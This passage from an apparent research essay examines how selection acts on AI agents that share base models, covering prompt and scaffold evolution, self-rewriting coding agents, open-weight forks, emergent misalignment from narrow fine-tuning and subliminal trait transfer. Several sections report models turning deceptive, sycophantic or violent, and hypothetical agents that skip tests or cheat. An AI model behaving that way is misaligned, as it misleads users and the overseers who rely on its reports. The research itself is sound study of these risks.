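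The link between models is not always public. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Both were wrong on about 22% of all questions, or roughly 3,000, so the agreement is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, which would count as two base models by brand but as one by behaviour.

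Open models have a similar problem because many people publish altered copies of other developers' work. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries that compress, fine-tune or repackage well-known models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, a group that mainly repackages models for use on personal computers, had the largest share of downloads of new models, at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. If downloads of repackaged copies are credited to the original developers, the market has fewer independent sources.

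Which way of counting is better depends on the trait under selection. A repackaged model that runs faster on a laptop may well be fitter than the original, and its copies inherit the improvement. It is therefore a separate variant when the trait is speed, but the same variant when the trait is a habit that the model acquired in training and that repackaging doesn't change.

### Flaws that fail together

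Most of the literature on shared models is about their drawbacks. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan defined algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They showed that it can leave decision-makers worse off when their decisions affect one another, as when companies compete for the same job applicants. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) summarises the 2021 finding that a shared scoring rule may look best to each company and still produce a worse overall outcome than independent evaluators who make more random mistakes.

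Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied the cost to the applicants. They call it outcome homogenisation when the same people receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker, and they measure it as

H = observed rate of failure everywhere / rate expected from independent failures

Suppose three companies screen the same applicants, and each wrongly rejects 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, all three wrongly reject 0.1% of applicants. If they use the same model in the same way, they all reject the same 10%, which is 100 times the rate for independent mistakes, so H is 100. Each company's accuracy is the same in both cases, so none of them would discover the problem by testing its own system.

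In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted the model. Training only a small final layer on top of an unchanged model led to more homogeneous outcomes than fine-tuning the whole model. The experiments used CLIP and RoBERTa, which are small and old by current standards, but the results are direct evidence that systems built on one base model need not all fail the same people.

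Using several models does not guarantee independent mistakes. Cohen and colleagues describe a small group of qualified applicants who are missing from a training dataset. Every model trained on that data may reject them, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from unqualified applicants. Collecting more data helps, but training more models on the same data does not.

Kim and colleagues simulated such a market with real résumés. Each company picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 companies, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have got none. However, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg have argued that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because companies fill about the same number of jobs and applicants with several offers can choose the one they prefer.

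Agents can also acquire a shared flaw suddenly. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer warns that a price change, an outage or a decline in safety at one model provider could affect hundreds of agents at once. Selection acts too slowly to contain such a failure, and if every available agent has the flaw, there is no better agent to select.

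A uniform population also keeps bad traits as firmly as good ones. Suppose that every agent in the software market runs on a base model that skips tests on one task in twenty, and that clients start checking for this and dropping the agents they catch. If the habit comes entirely from the shared weights, selection can't reduce it, because the replacements will skip tests just as often. The habit will persist until the provider retrains the model, clients move to another one, or someone finds instructions that suppress it.

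## Prompts and scaffolds on one shared model

If every agent ran on one base model, selection could act only on differences in prompts, tools, code and saved memory. According to the third premise of the monoculture argument, these would supply little heritable variation. A few experiments have tested this by holding the model fixed and letting the rest evolve.

### An arithmetic market

Pilgrim and colleagues ran populations of twenty agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 25 rounds. In each round, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents' only tool was for submitting an answer, so the model had to write out the working or guess. The founders' system prompts were twenty rewrites of a single two-sentence prompt.

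Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for wrong answers but charged 1 unit for every token an agent wrote. Agents with a negative balance went bankrupt, and new agents took their places. To make a new agent, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite its prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts was told the market's rules. The agents also had no memory and got no feedback, so none could adapt individually.

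An agent needed 80% accuracy to break even in the first market and had to write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. The founders averaged 37% accuracy and about 310 tokens per answer. At those averages, an agent would lose over 200 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth round.

A third, neutral condition had no money. The program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents, so only chance and the rewriting could change the population. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

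| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left, of 20 | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Late prompts in the first market contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". In the second market, some late prompts began "You are a silent calculator" or added "Silence is mandatory".

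Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though nothing there penalised accuracy. Agents that wrote more got more answers right; the correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and nearly the same within each condition. Language models multiply more reliably when they write out the intermediate steps. Selection for short answers therefore reduced accuracy too, a correlated response of the kind Lande's equation describes. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real systems also charge for tokens or limit them, and that in some fields nobody checks the answers.

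The change was also fast. Bankruptcies in the first market averaged 0.74 a round, or fewer than twenty in a whole run. Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points before the population had replaced itself once.

### Selection, chance and the rewriting model

In this experiment, rewrites of two sentences differed enough for a population to reach either 94% or 10% accuracy, depending on what the market charged for. The third premise is therefore false as a claim about all agents that share a model.

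Chance explains part of the loss of lineages, since about thirteen of the twenty founding lineages disappeared even in the neutral condition. That took nearly fifty replacements, while the market with fines lost about fifteen lineages in fewer than twenty replacements. When tokens cost money, eight of the ten runs ended with every agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. No differences among the founders remained in those eight runs, so any variation left had come from later rewrites.

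Those rewrites may not have been neutral. Accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 points, about half the rise in the market with fines. The change was not statistically significant (p = 0.117 after correction for the number of tests), but a real tendency could easily go undetected in ten runs. Sonnet 4.6 may tend to make prompts more elaborate, and elaborate prompts may lead to more working. That would change the population without any selection.

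The comparisons with the neutral condition allow for this. Final accuracy was 27 points higher than neutral in the market where errors were costly (p = 0.041) and 57 points lower in the market where tokens were costly (p = 0.005). Token use rose in the first market, but not clearly more than in the neutral condition, so Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute the rise to selection. The drop in accuracy in the second market is the strongest evidence of selection, because selection had to work against any tendency towards longer prompts.

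The experiment can't show how large the inherited differences are among agents that businesses actually use. Accuracy on its one task depends heavily on whether the model writes out its working, which a prompt can easily control. Few customers would keep an arithmetic service that was wrong nine times out of ten. The researchers switched off extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it answers, and prompts might have mattered less with it on. They chose five-digit numbers so that accuracy could rise or fall, and they adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction in a pilot.

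### Copying a model together with an attitude

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had already studied selection among agents on a shared model in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents played a donor game, in which a player can give up resources so that another player gains more. As Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, the more successful half of the agents survived each of ten generations and gave advice to newcomers, which then wrote their own strategies. With the same procedure, cooperation increased among agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among agents on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among agents on Gemini 1.5. The study had no neutral condition, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that a bias in how the models wrote new strategies could explain the changes.

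*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulates 512 users who each choose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude (cooperative or selfish). Users who imitate another user copy both choices, so selection acts on the pair. Occasional random changes to one choice or the other keep all the combinations available.

The table gives each model's and each attitude's share of users after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. These shares show whether the choice of model or attitude mattered more. If payoffs had no effect on copying, each model would average a third of the users and each attitude half. In the public goods game, contributions double and everyone shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gains if at least half the group contributes. In the shared resource game, harvesting too much depletes the stock.

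| Game | Group size | Most common model | Cooperative attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Gemini, 44% | 40% |
| Collective risk | 4 | GPT, 47% | 18% |
| Shared resource | 4 | Gemini, 84% | 56% |
| Public goods | 64 | GPT, 73% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 64 | GPT, 87% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 64 | Claude, 47% | 19% |

In the shared resource game with groups of four, selection acted almost entirely on the model. Gemini spread to 84% of users, split almost evenly between the two attitudes. In groups of 64, selection favored the selfish attitude in all three games and also strongly favored GPT in two of them.

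A single shared model would probably not have stopped the selfish attitude from spreading, though the study did not run the simulation with one model alone. In the public goods game with groups of 64, selfish users outnumbered cooperative ones by about eight to one on each of the three models. These ratios are rough because some shares are only 1% or 2%. The inherited difference between the attitudes was tiny. A prompt asked for a strategy that was, for example, "altruistic" or "opportunistic", and the model wrote it. Groups of 64 achieved between 4% and 23% of the possible range of total payoffs, compared with 57% to 91% for groups of four.

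### A scaffold that rewrites itself

A prompt is only one part of a scaffold. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) left the base model's weights unchanged and had a coding agent rewrite the code around the model. They named the system after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement, but they replaced the proof with a test.

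The population started with one agent and two tools, which ran commands and edited files. The program then repeated the following steps 80 times.

1. It picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examined the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and edited its own code to add it.
3. The program tested the new agent on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

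Agents with low scores stayed in the archive and kept a small chance of becoming parents. Twice, an ancestor of the final best agent scored lower than its parent. The results were worse when the researchers kept only the latest agent instead of an archive. They were also worse when the original agent did all the editing, because the gains tapered off early.

On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also edited their code. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the exercises. The improvements were fairly ordinary ones, such as letting agents view and replace part of a file instead of all of it, and having them try a task several times before a model picked the best attempt.

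This population began with no standing variation, so every difference arose during the run. The changes weren't random, because each parent had looked at its own failures first. The result shows how much a scaffold can add to a fixed model, but it is a poor guide to how quickly undirected changes would accumulate.

Zhang and colleagues also moved the evolved scaffold to two models that had played no part in the SWE-bench run.

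| Base model | SWE-bench score with the original scaffold | With the evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The improvement persisted when the model was changed, so people who copied this scaffold onto another model would keep part of its advantage, though how much would depend on the model. With the original scaffold, the three models scored within 4 points of each other and o3-mini scored highest. With the evolved scaffold, they were up to 26.5 points apart and o3-mini scored lowest. Better scaffolds can therefore increase the variance between base models as well as the variance within them.

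One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and later systems have mostly tried to search more efficiently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their whole line of descendants performs. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine's evolved scaffold scored 57% on an easier version of SWE-bench when researchers moved it to GPT-5, matching the best hand-designed scaffolds. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its tools while working on a task. The original Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, coding-specific procedure for suggesting improvements, but the agents in *Hyperagents* (2026) can rewrite that procedure too.

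### Dividing performance between model and scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine started from a deliberately simple scaffold, which left plenty to improve. Comparisons of hand-built agents better show how much scaffolds differ in practice.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, identified the model and scaffold behind as many public SWE-bench entries as they could. Among entries that used the same model with different scaffolds, the best and worst typically differed by 15.6 percentage points, compared with 12.0 among entries that used the same scaffold with different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks. These figures don't isolate the effect of the scaffold, because the teams also differed in skill and effort. Even repeated entries with the same model and scaffold typically differed by 5.4 points.

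Controlled experiments avoid that problem. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, combined three scaffolds with five models on questions that require web searches and work with files. After runs affected by a software fault were excluded, changing the scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 points on the harder questions. It changed GPT-5.5's score by about 6. Opus gained more on the harder questions than the two weaker Anthropic models, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Some of the gap between scaffolds may come from their tools, because the simplest scaffold browsed the web differently. In a much smaller test, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the scaffold setting on fifteen customer-service tasks, and the number GPT-4o solved rose or fell by up to four.

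Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after more than 25,000 agent runs in eight areas of science. The base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. But they used only two scaffolds, both simple loops in which the model calls a tool and reads the result, while the three models ranged from GPT-4o to the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two similar scaffolds will show little variance between scaffolds, just as agents that all run on one model show no variance between models.

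The broadest attempt, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), used 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model. It measured effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. The standard deviation was 0.78 between models and 0.79 between scaffolds. A scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise an agent's success rate from 50% to about 69%. The additional effect of particular pairings of model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 0.36.

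These estimates suggest what a monoculture would do to the agents on such a leaderboard. Squaring the standard deviations gives variances of 0.61 for models, 0.62 for scaffolds and 0.13 for pairings. If all the agents ran on one model, the first would disappear and the other two would remain:

(0.62 + 0.13) / (0.61 + 0.62 + 0.13) ≈ 55%

More than half of the lasting variance in performance would remain. This estimate is very uncertain because eleven of the thirteen scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark. The 95% interval for the scaffold's standard deviation runs from 0.06 to 1.74, which would put the remaining share between 18% and 84%. The calculation also leaves out effects specific to one benchmark or task.

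Which scaffold is best can depend on the model it is paired with. Liu and colleagues found pairs of scaffolds whose ranking reversed when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) offers one explanation of how scaffolds make a difference, based on a benchmark in which agents rerun the code behind published papers. When the code failed, agents using the Codex CLI scaffold repaired it directly 82% of the time, while those using CORE-Agent did so 49% of the time and otherwise rewrote it. Where agents had tried both methods, 96% of repairs succeeded, compared with 68% of rewrites.

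Developers can also train a model so that its performance depends less on the scaffold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model performs about equally well in scaffolds with different prompts and tools, and links this to the variety of tools and settings in its training data. If more developers train models this way, the variance among agents that share a model should fall.

All of these studies measured performance, which affects fitness only if customers can detect it and care about it. Customers may not be able to detect differences in performance among the top agents on SWE-bench. Liu and colleagues found that the ten best entries all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed on another 51, so only the remaining 164 could distinguish them. No two adjacent entries in the top thirty differed by more than chance could explain. Customers choosing among those agents would have more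 reason to compare price or speed, and scaffolds affect both.

None of these comparisons gives a separate figure for the system prompt, which usually counts as part of the scaffold. The arithmetic market is therefore the most direct evidence on prompts alone, and it covers only one task.

### Where the shared model sets a ceiling

Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model's capabilities limit what the Darwin Gödel Machine can achieve. Their transfer test supports this, since the same evolved scaffold scored 59.5% on one model and 33% on another.

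*AdaptEvolve* (Ray, Brahma and colleagues, 2026) shows the limit more directly. Its experiments ran the same evolutionary search with two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. The population consisted of candidate solutions to programming problems, not agents, and the model wrote each new version. On the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the search reached 62.3% with the 4-billion-parameter model and 75.2% with the 32-billion-parameter one. On an easier benchmark, the figures were 80.1% and 94.0%. The smaller model supplied worse variants, and selection could not make up for that within the number of steps allowed.

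Scaffolds can barely improve performance on some tasks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports that SICA, another coding agent that edits itself, did no better than the bare model on difficult mathematics and science questions.

Saved memory can improve the best performance agents reach, but only if some earlier agent got far enough. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents records of earlier successful runs. On a machine-learning task, one or two steps from such a record improved the results. On a task that involved identifying unknown chemicals, the records helped only when they were nearly complete. Agents that inherit such records can repeat a rare success, but a partial record won't help if the model can't finish the reasoning.

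New information can also raise the limit on what a system can do. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that a frozen model does not fix this limit if the system's environment keeps supplying information. Web searches, test results and a shop's order records all add things the model didn't learn in training.

A ceiling limits how far selection can improve a population, not how fast selection works below it. In the market that fined errors, accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100%, by which point little variation in it remained. The ceiling also applies only to traits that require ability. Agents in the other market needed no extra skill to stop showing their working, and in the 512-user simulation one word in a prompt was enough to make a strategy selfish. A weak base model would restrict those changes much less than it would restrict improvements in programming.

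Training can also limit harmful traits by making the model refuse or behave well under almost any scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds. Overall, the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, but the effects on individual models were sometimes large. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a scaffold that splits a task into parts and combines the results lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Some of this may come from how the scaffold presents the questions, because changing their format alone moved safety scores by 5 to 20 points. But if the effect also holds in ordinary use, and that scaffold spread among agents on Opus 4.6 because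 it was cheaper, the agents would become more sycophantic without any change to the shared model.

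## Fine-tunes and open-weight forks

The experiments with prompts and scaffolds did not change the base model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change the weights too, and every copy of the result inherits the change. Hugging Face offered about 1.88 million models in August 2025, many of them derived from other models on the site. That count overstates the variation among agents, because some ways of deriving a model barely change its behaviour and more than half of the models have hardly any users.

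### How developers derive one model from another

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. It produces a complete new set of weights, which other developers can fine-tune in turn.

Adapters are cheaper. A widely used kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds a small correction to each matrix of the original weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the adapted matrix as

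W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is the original matrix, α scales the correction, and B has only r columns and A only r rows, where r is the adapter's rank. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

Quantization stores each weight less precisely, so the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. It doesn't train the model towards new behaviour, so a quantized model is mostly a copy with rounding errors.

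Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. It is the closest thing models have to sexual reproduction, but averaging tends to reduce variation. If forks differ from their parent independently and by similar amounts, and a trait depends roughly linearly on the weights, averaging pairs of forks cuts the variance in that trait by about half.

Quantization, which introduces the least novelty of these methods, has grown fastest. Longpre and colleagues report that, among the most downloaded models, the share of downloads going to quantized models rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. The share for adapters and similar fine-tuning methods that need little compute rose from 6.1% to 8.8%, and the share for merged models fell from 3.8% to 1.3%.

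### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked each to the parent models its developer named. They treated a model's structured metadata, which lists its licence, task, languages and other labels, as its DNA. To compare two models, they counted the terms in each one's metadata, gave rarer terms more weight, and calculated a similarity score that is 1 when the mix of terms is identical.

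One family in the study descends from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members. Five of the base model's 18 children were fine-tunes and 13 were quantized copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had offspring. Across the site, adapters and quantized copies rarely have descendants, so Laufer and colleagues used only fine-tunes when they compared relatives.

These families are wide and shallow. The data include 191,072 parent–child pairs of fine-tuned models but only 40,922 grandparent–grandchild pairs. Each fine-tune has one parent in this analysis, so roughly four in five were made from a model that isn't itself recorded as a fine-tune, though a few chains reach nearly 40 generations.

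Models in the same family had more similar metadata than random pairs did, but traits often changed between parent and child. The licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 recorded inheritances, and the task, such as generating text or classifying images, changed in 23%.

The changes also tended to go in one direction. A single ordering of the twenty most common licences fit 84% of the licence changes. Most were from restrictive or commercial licences, such as Google's licence for its Gemma models, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent model's terms. For tasks, a single ordering fit 95% of changes. Models that supported many languages tended to have children that listed only English.

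### Siblings that change in the same direction

Laufer and colleagues found that siblings were more alike, on average, than parent and child. If the changes from parent to child were random, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because each sibling would have changed independently.

A simple model shows what this implies for variation. Put the parent at zero on some scale, and let each child's position be

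xᵢ = μ + εᵢ

where μ is a shift that all the children share and εᵢ is the child's own deviation, with mean zero and variance σ². The average squared difference between parent and child is μ² + σ², and between two siblings it is 2σ². Siblings are therefore more alike than parent and child when μ² is greater than σ², meaning that the shared shift is larger than the typical individual deviation.

Suppose that fine-tuning shifts a trait by an average of μ = 3, with a standard deviation of σ = 1 across forks. The average squared difference is then 10 between parent and child but only 2 between siblings. The variance among the forks is 1, whether there are ten of them or ten thousand. Anyone who judged the forks' variety by their distance from the parent would greatly overestimate it. The shared shift changes the population's average, as a provider's update to a rented model does, but it adds no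 variation among the forks for selection to act on.

How far this applies to real forks is uncertain, because metadata can change when behaviour does not, as when a developer replaces a licence without changing the weights. Siblings can also look alike because their developers used the same software to fill in the description. About 30% of derived models have documentation labelled as automatically generated. The sampling also favours large families, since a parent with 1,000 children contributes 499,500 sibling pairs and one with ten contributes 45.

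*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for which of two related models is the parent, using a third model from the same family. For each candidate, the test measures the angle between the changes in weights that lead from it to the other two models. The changes from a parent to two of its children usually point in nearly unrelated directions. The changes from a child to its parent and to its sibling are more closely aligned, because both partly undo the child's own training.

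The test identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions across 176 language models from 16 families. Its algebra implies that the parent scores lower than the child exactly when the child's sibling is closer to the parent than to the child. So siblings usually differ more from each other than from their parent in weights, though not in metadata.

However, models with different weights can still behave similarly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three fine-tunes trained on medical, financial and sports data. The fine-tunes gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

 

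### A narrow fine-tune with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on many others. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming examples with hidden security flaws and then asked it questions unrelated to code. Some answers recommended violence to make quick money or called for the end of humanity. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

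In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports that a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Presenting the same code as material for a security course removed most of the effect.

Later work confirmed the effect but found that it varies greatly between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure and secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned on insecure code in each of two training runs. Misalignment appeared late in training, so a developer could stop before it appeared and keep an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. In Nadaf's own experiments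 with a 14-billion-parameter model, training on the security-course version produced at least as many misaligned answers as training on the plain insecure code.

The broadest comparison is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out questions from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour, with r as the rate before fine-tuning and r′ as the rate afterwards, they calculated

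Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The average increase, as a fraction of the largest increase possible, ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The first figure may be too high because Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability. The second may be too low because the adapters reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture. Fine-tuning on harmless answers to the same prompts had almost no effect.

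Fine-tunes with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. Among 1,317 pairs with identical rates on Betley's eight questions, the largest difference in any single behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what measurement error would produce. A developer can therefore create a heritable difference in behaviour by changing a small part of a model.

Some directions of change are more likely than others, however. Deception increased on average in all eight models and was the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets. Nadaf found a possible reason in a set of directions in the model's internal activity that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one and exist before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking them during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, though it also removed the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. Strengthening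 them in the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues similarly found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict how well aligned its answers are afterwards. Forks of one parent may therefore share a tendency towards the same failures, much like the shared shift μ.

A copy of a misaligned fork inherits all of its misalignment, but a model fine-tuned from that fork may not. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), about 40 examples of good behaviour were enough to realign a misaligned Qwen model. A trait this fragile could disappear when a developer adapts the fork for another purpose.

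None of these experiments measured whether misaligned forks spread. Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuning made answers less coherent in all eight models, by as much as 26.5 percentage points. Customers would probably avoid the worst of these models. Schreiber and Goldstein's result also suggests that developers rarely need to accept broad misalignment to get good performance on a task. A fork that cheats only when cheating gives it an advantage would be more likely to spread than one that recommends crimes to its users.

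### Traits that pass through training data

A model can also acquire traits from a model that is not its parent. Developers often train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", and the student can pick up the teacher's traits even when the outputs contain no reference to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe and repeat the basic experiment. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves, say, owls. The teacher then continues sequences of random numbers, and the researchers discard any output that contains something else. They fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining outputs and ask for its favourite animal. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher without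 the prompt.

The effect appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and more weakly in Gemma 3 4B, but was almost absent in Ministral 8B. When the teacher's prompt expressed a love of Donald Trump, the Qwen student named Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often.

The original experiments suggested that teacher and student must start from the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models whose random starting weights and order of training data they could vary separately. The table gives the share of runs in which the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the typical gain in those runs.

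| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A teacher model can pass a preference to a student without sharing its base, but a shared base makes the effect much stronger. The advantage is less clear when the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word, as in some current training methods. In 13 of 30 pairings of different models, a teacher made from a different model passed on more of its preference than one made from the student's own base.

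Studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the adapter's rank and disappeared with full fine-tuning, but Tang and colleagues observed it with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues also found that it depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The rate before training was 8.9%. Companies write their own system prompts for agents, so a preference passed on in this way might often stay hidden.

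Models can pass on skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after training on unrelated data from a skilled teacher model. No system prompt tested worked as well. Inheritance is also inexact, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training often strengthens related traits along with the teacher's own.

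Subliminal learning could make forks more or less varied. If many developers train on data from one popular fork, their models will become more alike. If they use different teachers, each teacher may add something different. In either case, developers who choose a teacher for its skill at mathematics may pass on an unrelated habit without noticing.

### Recognising a fork's ancestor

Forks usually behave enough like their parent for researchers to identify it. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) identified parents from outputs alone. They gave models unfinished sentences and compared the next words that each predicted. Their collection had 455 models from Hugging Face with up to 3 billion parameters. When a model had two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both in 96% of cases. It named an average of 2.1 models, so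 it included few that were not ancestors.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared models using only their weights. For each layer, they took the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and compared how this number changed from layer to layer in each pair of models. Across more than 110 pairs, models from the same base remained highly similar even after different post-training. Models of different sizes from the same series were less similar, and unrelated models were the least similar.

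These results support the monoculture argument up to a point. Most of what a model acquired in pretraining survives in its forks, so a gap in the base model's knowledge will probably survive too, and selection among the forks could do little about it. But a test of ancestry relies on what has stayed the same, so it can succeed even when one trait has changed greatly. An adapter with 0.4% as many weights as the matrix it modifies would leave plenty of evidence of the base model, and similar adapters produced most of the misaligned models described above.

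### Which forks people use

Selection can act on differences between forks only to the extent that people use the forks. Longpre and colleagues found that 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face had at least 200 downloads, and that these accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. The remaining models, about 55% of the total, shared the other 2.4%. The 2,875 most downloaded models, about 0.15% of the total, received 49.6% of downloads, though this group includes base models as well as forks.

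People who use derived models are often using repackaged copies, which should behave much like the originals. Three groups that specialise in these copies (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

The effect on variance is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a share q of agents run on forks and the rest on the original model. If the forks are as fit as the original on average, but their fitnesses have a variance of s², the variance in the whole population is

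V = q × s²

With s = 0.1, the variance is 0.01 if every agent runs on a fork and 0.0005 if only 5% do. A million unused forks add nothing to the variance, although any of them could add to it if people started to copy it.

Forks also add little variation where developers keep their weights private, as with the GPT, Claude and Gemini models behind most well-known agents. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but customers depend on the company to keep offering it. Van der Weijden and colleagues could not repeat the original experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4 models because the fine-tuning service those experiments used was no longer available.

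Nobody appears to have tracked what happens to forks when a new base model replaces their parent. The old weights remain available, so a fork can stay in use indefinitely. But its developer can't transfer the changes directly to the new model, because an adapter or a set of altered weights fits only the old one. The developer has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new model, so the new fork inherits the old fork's training data and recipe but not its weights.

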